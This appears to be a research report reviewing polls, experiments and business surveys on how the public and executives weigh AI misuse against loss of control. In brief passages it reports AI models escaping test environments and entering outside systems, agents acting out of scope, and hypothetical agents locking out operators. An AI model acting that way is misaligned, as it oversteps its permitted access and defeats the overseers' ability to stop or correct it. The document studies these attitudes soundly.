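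Repeating the forced-choice question would show whether the 33% falls as the incidents drop out of the news. A fall would suggest that the incidents had raised the figure, but a repeat still couldn't show how Americans would have answered in March.

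## Experiments on what changes people's minds

Experiments help make up for the shortage of earlier polls. Researchers give different texts to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions, so any difference in the answers that is too large to be chance must come from the texts. In such tests, warnings that AI could destroy humanity make people see this as more possible, and there is little sign that the warnings make them care less about present harms. But the same warnings do badly when researchers ask which messages would move people to act. No published experiment appears to have compared a warning about misuse with an equally grave one about loss of control.

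### The distraction argument

Some critics say that talk of runaway AI draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) trace a sharper version, in which the warnings also suit technology companies, to a 2023 *Scientific American* article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had raised a similar worry in 2016, before ChatGPT.

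A House of Lords committee took a milder line. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on nearer dangers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It listed cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. These are all misuse, so this version of the distraction argument is largely a complaint that loss of control gets attention that misuse deserves.

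The argument is that readers may worry less about deepfakes after reading a story about extinction, and that institutions may give money and time to the wrong problem. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the reply from defenders of the warnings that both concerns can coexist. An experiment with headlines can test only the claim about readers.

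### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and each person took part in only one of three experiments. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same for all three topics.

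The table shows how the headlines about a threat to humanity changed average answers compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they also calculated stricter significance figures. The table's labels are based on these.

| Answer | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
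| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, could be chance |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. The effect is modest, but it came from five headlines and appeared in both experiments that included the question.

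Only the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, in May, supports the distraction argument. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The third experiment, in June, was larger and did not replicate this result. Its figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with a fall as large as the one in May. Half of the May sample was British and the June sample was entirely American, so the headlines might also have affected people differently in the two countries.

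People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They also rated the two as roughly equal in impact, which is odd because a threat to humanity should score higher than biased software. Perhaps the ten-point scale left too little room above "very bad", or people who thought extinction absurd refused to give it a high score on any measure.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a reader who learns about one danger forgets another. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because by 2024 the control group had also lived through the warnings of 2023. If those warnings had distracted the public, they would have distracted every group alike, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. People also rated each harm separately, so they didn't have to choose between worries, whereas newspapers and parliaments have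 limited space and time and do have to choose. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The comparison is also between loss of control and a category broader than misuse. Hoes and Gilardi define the existential story as one about AI that eludes human control, but their immediate harms include bias and job losses as well as deepfakes and misinformation. A fall in concern about misuse alone could therefore have gone unnoticed.

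### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers people who sat through an hour of argument, rather than spending a minute or two reading five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard University based on his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to interpret human values. The audience asked questions at the end.

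About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but this overstates the change, because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median a whole band. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it.

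People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. That question used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement, which 70% of American voters endorsed in a July 2023 poll. The question doesn't measure how salient the risk is to people.

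Newcomers moved most.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might well have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would produce part of the pattern by itself. The drop in experts' estimates comes from two people.

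The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Its starting median was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. There was also no control group, and people who answer the same question twice in an evening, with the speaker in the room, may raise their answer because they sense that they are supposed to. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure, and Soares has an obvious interest in the result. Giving the survey twice to the audience of a different lecture would have been an easy improvement. The study suggests that an hour of argument can move people who are curious and new to the subject, but it does not show how far the same argument would move anyone else.

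### Does human-like language make AI more frightening?

Critics of AI coverage often say that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make software seem like a being with a will of its own. If so, ordinary journalism could be increasing fear of loss of control without mentioning any danger. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed answers from 815 Americans recruited through Prolific, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

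Each person answered questions, read seven or eight pages of neutral explanatory articles and answered more questions. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The researchers wrote two versions of each set of articles. For example, some people read that nobody understands how language models think and make decisions, while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

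Hou and colleagues measured fear of losing control by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as one saying that humans may one day be unable to turn advanced AI off. To measure how people assign responsibility, they described a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and asked people to rank the user, the company and the AI system by how much each was to blame.

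With both technologies combined, human-like language made no meaningful difference to either. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures. On loss of control, however, that result relies on the data for recommendation systems such as Netflix's, which few people expect to escape human control. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive on loss of control and on how much people blamed the user or the AI system, though blame of the company did not change.

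The 97 people who read about catastrophe became much more negative about AI's effect on society. Their trust in safety testing also fell, but that finding is less certain because the researchers used different questions before and after, and the later ones may have led to more negative answers. The questions about loss of control have the same weakness, and their result was inconclusive. This doesn't affect the main comparison, because readers of both versions got the same questions. An article's subject apparently matters more than whether its verbs suit a person or a machine, at least after one reading.

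### Worry is easier to raise than action

Campaigners want to know which messages make people sign a petition or write to a politician. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

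Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, appealing mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk ranked last. If weapons stand for misuse and existential risk for loss of control, this is the closest anyone has come to comparing the two fears directly, and misuse ranked higher. But people judged which messages seemed compelling, and nobody measured whether the messages changed their minds. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could lower its average. An odd message about an AI therapist did this to mental health, and a badly written one about extinction could have done the same to existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to lead with everyday harms, which their results favour.

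A British trial's results match the earlier findings on extinction but not on jobs. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the scores relative to the leading harm, in which case 14 is not the percentage of readers who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may explain the ranking, since people can direct their anger about environmental damage at the owner of a nearby data centre. The lab had also planned to test AI warfare and surveillance,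 which are closer to misuse, according to its funding proposal on Manifund.

People also find concrete claims about AI's benefits more persuasive than abstract ones. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, tested arguments for AI in a randomised experiment on 2,004 British adults. A promise of shorter waiting times in the health service was more persuasive than grander visions of a transformed society.

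Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, even though pessimism about its effect on work is widespread. They ran an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and counted signatures on real online petitions.

Personal experience of AI seems to change people's minds less than information does. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an "AI boss" and weeks later asked for their views on AI in public policy. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that working for the AI made little difference to those views, while factual information shifted them significantly. This is another reason to doubt that Americans'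 fear of extinction dipped in 2024 because they had got used to chatbots.

Real incidents may persuade people when abstract warnings don't. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had groups of conservative and liberal men and women react to messages about AI risk (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The sequence that worked with every group began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes. But these were focus groups without random assignment, so they can't show that the escape story persuaded people.

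### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments isolates the cause of the harm. When people respond less to extinction than to weapons or jobs, they may care less about loss of control, or they may find extinction remote and hard to picture whatever causes it. The word "control" in a title also doesn't mean that a study is about losing control of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment on why people feel they lose control, meaning their say over decisions about taxes, welfare and bail.

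A direct test would keep the harm the same and change only the culprit. All participants would read about a two-week regional blackout. In one version, extortionists order an AI agent to shut down the grid. In another, the agent that runs the grid locks out its operators and ignores their commands. A third group would read that a storm caused the blackout, to measure the effect of reading about any blackout. None of the experiments above on misuse or loss of control varied the messenger. Researchers could do so here by attributing half of the AI stories to the head of an AI company and half to an independent engineer.

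Everyone would then rate both fears separately, answer Quinnipiac's question about humans and AI agents, rank AI among other issues and be offered a petition to sign. If 33% of the storm group chose AI agents, as in Quinnipiac's poll, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 38%. They should repeat the questions a month later, because a fear that fades in a week is unlikely to affect a vote. The separate ratings would also show whether the story of the disobedient agent made people more afraid of extortionists too, as the incidents of summer 2026 may have done.

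## How executives rank AI risks

Business leaders still see AI risk mainly as misuse, and especially as cyberattacks on their own companies. They also worry about systems that fail, about regulators and lawsuits, and about rivals that get more out of AI than they do. Loss of control barely appears in survey results, but the big business surveys rarely offer it as an answer. In 2023, when a Yale professor asked chief executives whether AI could end humanity, two in five said it could.

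### A technology in need of rules

In 2016 the World Economic Forum, which hosts the Davos meeting of business and political leaders, asked nearly 900 experts which emerging technologies needed better governance. AI and robotics came first and biotechnology second among the twelve technologies listed, and the World Economic Forum (2016) called the two "clear outliers".

The survey shows an early wish for rules, but not which danger respondents wanted them to prevent. An expert might have been thinking of autonomous weapons, unsafe driverless cars or a machine that nobody could switch off. The survey contributed to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017), which had a chapter on AI and already discussed machines with general intelligence.

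Yet AI was not among that report's top five global risks for either likelihood or impact. Extreme weather ranked first for likelihood and weapons of mass destruction ranked first for impact. The closest risk to AI misuse was large-scale data fraud or theft, which ranked fifth for likelihood. The respondents came from universities, civil society and governments as well as business, so neither result reflects the views of executives alone.

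### Could AI destroy humanity?

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor, polled 119 chief executives at the online Yale CEO Summit in June 2023, including those of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 8% said AI could do so in five years and 34% said ten. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

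The 42% amounts to about 50 people. A random sample the size of the whole survey would have a margin of error of about nine points. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the summit was invitation-only, so this sample was not random. The executives also answered within weeks of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, which may have raised the figure.

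The reported answers also included no suitable option for an executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years. Nor did they include one for an executive who thought it possible but wasn't worried, since the last answer combined "never" with "not worried".

A companion question makes the poll harder to interpret. When asked whether people overstate the potential catastrophe from AI, 42% of the executives said yes and 58% said no. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16%, or about 19 people, said that AI could never destroy humanity but that the danger was not overstated. They may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something smaller, such as a crippling cyberattack or mass unemployment. Someone may also have swapped the labels on one question, since both questions split 42% to 58%, though neither news report suggests this.

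So the same poll could support a headline that most chief executives were not worried and another that most thought the danger was real. They agreed much more about AI's benefits, with 87% saying that people do not overstate the opportunity.

Like most questions about extinction, neither of these named a cause, so the 42% doesn't separate misuse from loss of control. Sonnenfeld divided business leaders into five camps by their enthusiasm for AI and for regulating it, so the camps don't show which danger they had in mind either.

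### AI climbs the corporate rankings

Most later business surveys asked about risks to companies. The German insurer Allianz (2026) publishes an annual ranking of business risks, in which AI came 11th in 2021, 12th in 2022, 14th in 2023, 12th in 2024 and 10th in 2025. In January 2026, 32% of respondents chose AI, and it rose to second, behind cyber incidents. It was in the top three for small, mid-sized and large companies, and in every region.

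The release of ChatGPT had no visible effect on this ranking. AI fell two places and then regained them, even as more Britons came to see it as a likely cause of human extinction. The biggest change came between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Allianz links it to companies' growing use of AI in their core operations, which it says often outpaces rules and staff training.

A jump of eight places can overstate a change, because many items in the middle of a list may be only a few percentage points apart. But the Conference Board, an American business research group, found a similar rise. It works with the Business Council, an association of chief executives, to survey the heads of large US companies every quarter about the risks to their industries.

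In the third quarter of 2024, CEOs' top three risks were cyber, geopolitical instability, and legal and regulatory uncertainty, according to the Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Declined Slightly in Q3 2024* (2024). By October 2025, AI had joined cyber and geopolitics at the top, Axios reported in *CEOs grow more apprehensive as tariff uncertainty weighs* (2025). The later figures come from Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) and two Conference Board publications, *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2 2026* (2026) and *US CEO Confidence*.

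| Quarter | AI and new technology | Cyber | Geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | not in the top three | first | second |
| Q4 2025 | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| Q1 2026 | 60%, first | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | behind geopolitics | nearly two thirds, first | 62% |
| Q3 2026 | 58% | 63% | 53% |

The Conference Board began asking about AI only in 2024, so AI's absence from the top three that year may mean little. Its changes in rank in 2026 also mean little, because the samples were small, with 142 chief executives answering in the first quarter and 136 in the third. The fall from 60% to 58% could easily be chance, and so could the earlier rise from 53%. It is safer to conclude that AI reached the top three by late 2025 and stayed there. Allianz's ranking suggests the same timing, well before AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had entered outside systems.

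Fieldwork for the Conference Board's next survey ended on 27 July, three days before the first of those disclosures, and the following round ran from 21 September to 5 October. The two rounds measured concern just before the incidents and again after them, which the polls of the public mostly did not. *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reports that concern about cybersecurity, AI and geopolitics all rose significantly.

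The incidents may explain part of that rise, but they don't explain the growing concern about geopolitics well. Executives were also worried about international tensions and higher oil costs when they answered, as the Conference Board's chief economist pointed out in EconoTimes' *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (2026). People may rate every risk higher when they feel gloomier.

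### What executives mean by AI risk

Executives who rank "AI" as a high risk could be worried about almost any danger from it. Allianz's examples for its AI category are implementation challenges, liability exposures, and misinformation or disinformation. The first is usually malfunction, the second is a legal risk, and the third is mostly misuse. None of the examples involves loss of control, in which people cannot correct a system.

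Allianz also sorts the risks that respondents pointed to into three groups.

| Group | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Operational | Business interruption, failed or misaligned systems, errors that spread through automated work |
| Legal and compliance | Breaches of new regulations, liability for harm, official sanctions |
| Reputational | Brand damage from misinformation, unethical use of AI, data breaches or biased decisions |

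These categories sort problems by the kind of harm they would do to the company, which can hide a loss of control. Suppose an AI agent at an insurance firm locks staff out of the claims system and spends a weekend paying false claims. The firm would have an operational loss while the system was down, a legal problem once the regulator got involved and a reputational problem once newspapers reported it. It would record all three, but none of those records would show that staff had tried to stop the agent and failed.

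Allianz's term "misaligned" comes closest to loss of control, but it is listed beside interruptions and spreading errors, so respondents were probably thinking of systems that do the wrong thing rather than systems that resist correction. Misuse is also hard to count. Cyber risk is a separate category in the ranking, so a respondent afraid of AI-assisted hackers may have chosen that instead of AI.

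The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a more useful question by having executives name the three AI risks that concerned them most. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) covers 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. The 2025 figures below are calculated from the changes it reports.

| AI risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | 65% | 53% |
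| Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions | 48% | 41% |
| Regulation and compliance | 44% | 39% |
| Technological failure | 32% | 38% |
| Geopolitical instability | 7% | 17% |
| Environmental impact of AI | 5% | 13% |

Privacy and cybersecurity remained the leading concern. This is mostly a fear of misuse, although a company can also expose data through carelessness.

The second item is much broader than loss of control because it includes the words "or understanding". A banker whose AI model turns down a loan without giving a reason doesn't understand the decision. She might well say that she doesn't control it either, even if she could switch the model off. Another executive could choose the same answer because he fears an agent that ignores commands. The share of BCG's respondents who put loss of control among their top three AI risks could therefore be anything up to 41%, and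 is probably much smaller.

The figure for this answer was also seven points lower than a year earlier, so it gives no sign that fear of losing control was spreading among executives at the start of 2026. But the fall doesn't show that they were less worried, because everyone chose a top three and one risk could gain only if another lost. The falls in the first three rows add up to 24 points, as do the rises in the last three. Technological failure gained six points, which suggests that more executives had encountered AI that didn't work. Some of the change may also come from who answered, since BCG had a larger sample in 2026 than in 2025.

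The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 100 chief executives about cybersecurity, so their answers naturally focused on security concerns. In 2025 chief executives were most concerned about ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In 2026 they ranked online fraud and phishing first and weaknesses in AI systems second. Executives whose companies were best prepared for cyberattacks ranked AI weaknesses first, while companies' heads of information security still ranked ransomware first.

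When asked specifically about generative AI, 30% of these chief executives named data leaks as the most significant security concern and 28% named attackers' growing capabilities. Attackers who use AI are clearly misusing it, but a leak can be accidental, as when an employee pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot. The sample was just over 100, so the gap between the two answers is about two people.

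Peck reports that 94% of 131 chief executives in the Conference Board's autumn 2026 survey placed cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns, the largest figure of all. This is the best evidence that executives think first of misuse, though some may have been thinking of that summer's break-ins by AI models being tested, which were closer to loss of control.

### The fear of falling behind

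Some of the AI risk that executives see is the risk of having too little of it. When AI topped the Conference Board's list in February 2026, Axios linked the result to nervous stock markets, where a viral report or a post on X could push down a company's shares. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had lost 15% of its value since the start of the year. CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, described a different competitive risk, which is that companies that invest too little in AI may do worse than bolder rivals.

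The share of chief executives planning to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35% in the same quarter. Not all of the planned spending was for AI, but the increase is more consistent with a fear of being left behind than with a fear of the technology. In the next survey, the Conference Board found that 56% expected AI to have only a moderate impact on their industry. Executives who expect a moderate impact are unlikely to be thinking of human extinction when they call AI a top risk.

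When BCG asked chief executives how they felt about investing in AI, 26% of those in the United Kingdom said they felt pressure to act or risk falling behind, compared with 23% in the United States and 3% in India. Half of all the chief executives thought their own job depended on getting AI right. If AI failed to pay off within a year, only 6% of the organisations surveyed planned to cut their investment, while 70% would carry on, perhaps with a change of strategy, and 24% would put in more resources or hire outside experts.

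Unlike most voters, executives give AI a high priority, but they are focused on adopting it. Among Allianz's respondents, 44% thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and 19% thought the opposite. Only a third put strong governance of automation's ethical issues, including privacy and job losses, among their three most important actions.

In another survey the Conference Board published in January 2026, American chief executives were more pessimistic about AI than those elsewhere. HR Dive (2026) reports that 38% of them expected AI to have a negative impact on their companies that year, the highest share in the world. The survey covered more than 1,700 executives in North America, Europe and Asia, according to Fox Business' *US CEOs fear economic uncertainty more than their global peers* (2026). Yet the most common AI priority among the Americans, at 46%, was better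 data for measuring the return on their investment, which is a financial concern rather than one about misuse or loss of control.

### Dangers to the world, now and in ten years

The World Economic Forum asks about risks to the world rather than to a firm. In August and September 2025 it surveyed 1,302 people about 33 global risks. Respondents chose the risk most likely to cause a worldwide crisis in 2026, then rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 over two years and over ten years. The results below are from the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

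| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4% chose it) | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7% chose it) | 2nd | 4th |

AI ranked eighth on one question about the near future and 30th on another. The first question counted only each respondent's top choice, so about 50 people were enough to put AI in the top ten. The second averaged everyone's ratings, so a small group of very alarmed respondents could not raise the average much. The first question also measured likelihood while the second measured severity, and a likely crisis may not be especially severe.

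The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either saw AI's harms as distant or counted them under more immediate risks, such as war and misinformation. The wording of the list makes the second explanation plausible, since someone who fears that deepfakes will decide an election could give misinformation a 7 and AI a 3, even though deepfakes are made with AI. If many respondents did this, AI's low rank considerably understates concern about misuse.

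AI's rise from 30th to fifth is the largest for any risk between the two periods. It could reflect a belief that AI will one day escape control, but the question is too broad to show this. It defines the risk as "intended or unintended negative consequences" of AI for people, businesses, ecosystems and economies, which includes a fraudster's deepfake, a faulty medical program and a machine takeover. The World Economic Forum itself emphasises harms ranging from damage to labour markets and the reliability of information to the use of autonomous weapons.

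Only 38% of respondents to the survey for the *Global Risks Report 2026* came from business, according to an appendix to the report. Another 24% came from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from government and international organisations. The overall ranking could therefore differ a good deal from the one executives alone would give.

The same appendix includes a separate survey of more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies, conducted from March to June 2025. The executives picked the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years from a list of 34. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked first in Kuwait and in Germany, where they were ahead of an economic downturn, second in Ghana and third in Indonesia. In Canada and Brazil, an economic downturn ranked first and AI was not in the top five.

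The contrast between Germany and Canada is hard to explain because they are similarly wealthy. It may depend partly on which business groups recruited the respondents in each country. AI was also a single item on this list, so German executives could have been worried about cyberattacks, about factories losing ground to Chinese and American rivals, or about jobs.

### Sorting the answers

The table below puts each answer about AI from these surveys under the cause that fits it best. It leaves out general answers about cyber risk, fraud and misinformation, because those dangers exist without AI.

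| Type of risk | Answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Privacy and cybersecurity (53%, BCG); cybersecurity threats (94%, Peck); weaknesses in AI systems (second place) and attackers' capabilities (28%, both World Economic Forum) | 4 |
| Malfunction | Operational risks (Allianz); technological failure (38%, BCG); data leaks (30%, World Economic Forum) | 3 |
| Loss of control | Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions (41%, BCG) | 1 at most |
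| Legal or competitive | Legal and compliance risks (Allianz); regulation (39%) and pressure to act or fall behind (3% in India to 26% in the United Kingdom, both BCG) | 3 |
| Structural harm or other | Environmental impact (13%) and geopolitical instability (17%, both BCG) | 2 |
| Mixed, or no cause given | AI could destroy humanity (42%, Egan); reputational risks (Allianz); adverse outcomes of AI (World Economic Forum); AI and new technology (up to 60%, Axios); negative impact on the company (38%, HR Dive) | 5 |

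Misuse leads the other named causes by one answer, and the classification of some answers is debatable. Malfunction would lead if it included privacy and cybersecurity, on the grounds that many leaks are accidents. It would also lead if it included weaknesses in AI systems, since a weakness is a fault until somebody exploits it.

The case for misuse depends more on how many executives chose each answer than on a count of the answers. Counting each answer once gives the environment, chosen by 13%, the same weight as cybersecurity, chosen by 94%. Security was the most popular answer in BCG's survey, and almost every chief executive chose it in the Conference Board's. The general risks left out of the table also support this case, since cyber incidents rank first for Allianz, and fraud and phishing rank first among the chief executives in the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*.

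Still, the largest group of answers has no clear cause, and it includes the results that made headlines. When a newspaper reports that executives rank AI as their first or second biggest risk, readers can't tell whether the executives fear hackers, software failures, lawsuits or richer competitors.

Executives and the American public both rank misuse ahead of loss of control, but they have different victims in mind. Quinnipiac's respondents were choosing between two kinds of harm to humanity, while executives who name cybersecurity are usually thinking of their own companies' data and money.

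### Why the lists leave out loss of control

Surveys of business risks have good reasons to leave out the worst AI dangers, because they are meant to help a company decide what to insure, which laws to prepare for and where to spend money. An AI system that escaped all human control would harm a company's rivals and customers as well as the company, and no insurer would be left to pay the claim. A retailer can also do very little about a model that another company is training, though it can teach its staff to spot fake invoices.

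AI risk can also be an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. If a company's use of AI adds slightly to a danger that everyone shares, the company bears only a tiny part of the expected harm but keeps all the profit. Its chief executive could worry about the danger as a parent or a citizen and still leave it off a list of threats to the business. The Yale poll asked executives about humanity, and many gave an answer that would not belong in a ranking of threats to their industries.

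The timing of surveys also affects which risks executives mention. The Conference Board's confidence survey looks six months ahead, and Allianz repeats its ranking every year. Executives who think a loss of control is possible in fifteen years would have little reason to mention it in either, even if they considered it the greatest danger.

The organisations that run the surveys also ask about the risks they know. Allianz sells insurance and BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so their clients can pay them to deal with operational failures, liability and cyberattacks. Neither company has much commercial reason to add a survey item about AI that nobody can stop. Surveys about AI agents that exceed their instructions come closer to loss of control, though they too mostly present it as a problem for the firm.

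None of these reasons applies to the World Economic Forum's survey, which covers the whole world, looks ten years ahead and lists nuclear weapons and ecosystem collapse among its risks. Respondents could nominate a missing risk, but people rarely write in an answer when given a long list, and anyone worried about runaway AI would have found an AI item there to rate.

The World Economic Forum most likely uses a single category for AI risks because it wanted a short list of broad categories that it could compare from year to year. However, it has divided a category before. Its survey of executives lists cyber insecurity and cyber warfare separately, while its global survey lists only cyber insecurity. Dividing "adverse outcomes of AI" into harm from people who misuse AI and harm from systems that people cannot stop would add one line to the questionnaire and show for the first time how 11,000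 executives rank the two.

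## AI agents, company filings and insurance

AI agents have brought a small-scale version of loss of control into ordinary companies. In three surveys from 2026, roughly a third of respondents reported that an agent or another AI system had done real damage at their company. But the survey questions were mostly about permissions, records and response times, and hardly covered whether an agent had resisted being stopped. Companies, in their reports to investors, and insurers, in their policy exclusions, also treat AI mainly as a source of embarrassment, lawsuits and financial loss.

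### What "gone rogue" means

Chief information officers (CIOs), who run companies' computer systems, had reported AI agents breaking company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). In September 2026 several news sites described this more dramatically, saying that agents had "gone rogue" at more than half of British firms. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, added the subheading "Don't say Skynet", after the AI in the *Terminator* films.

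Suppose a hotel chain lets an AI agent give refunds of up to £200. A guest complains at length, and the agent refunds £900. It has broken policy and cost the hotel money, so the CIO could truthfully report a rogue agent. But the next morning a manager notices the refund and withdraws the agent's access to the payment system, and the refunds stop. This would be loss of control only if the agent found a way to keep paying refunds and the manager could not stop it.

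A policy breach can also happen because a hacker gave the agent false instructions, which would be misuse, or because an employee gave it the wrong permissions. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Those agents were not necessarily resisting anyone, since an agent can delete a database by accident.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the real risk lies in what agents can access as well as in what they can do. On this view, an agent is like a new employee with too many keys. The comparison fits the hotel well, because an agent that can't reach the payment system can't give refunds. It fits less well when a system gains access on its own, as AI companies' models did to real outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

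### From 29% to 99%

How common these episodes seem depends on what a survey counts. Harris Poll surveyed 685 CIOs in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises a survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large listed American companies, which the accounting and consulting firm EY published in September.

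Two other surveys used wider definitions. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) covers 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. EY and Oxford Economics published a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders in December, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*.

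| Survey | What it counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA for Cequence | Agent acted out of scope, with measurable impact | 29% | Mascellino |
| Harris Poll for Dataiku | Agent broke policy and affected the business or customers | 31% | The News International |
| EY, September | AI incident with material negative effects | 36% | Neely |
| EMA for Cequence | Agent acted out of scope | 65% | Mascellino |
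| Censuswide for IBM | AI-related incident reached the board or senior leadership | 80% | Nordqvist |
| EY and Oxford Economics | Agent problem or near miss that needed intervention or remedy | 99% | EconoTimes |

The figures for actual harm alone are similar, at 29% to 36%, although the surveys used different samples and wording. EY's 36% covers incidents involving any AI, so agents may have caused only some of them.

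EMA's 65% probably combines the 29% of respondents who reported an impact with the 35.6% who caught a near miss before it did material harm. If so, more than half of the companies in that figure stopped the agent in time.

IBM's 80% includes data exposure, security breaches and bad decisions by AI as well as agent failures. The respondents were executives, so almost by definition many of the incidents they knew about had reached senior leadership. EY's 99% is even less informative, because the survey did not assess severity. An email that an agent addressed to the wrong customer would count, even if an employee caught the mistake before the email went out.

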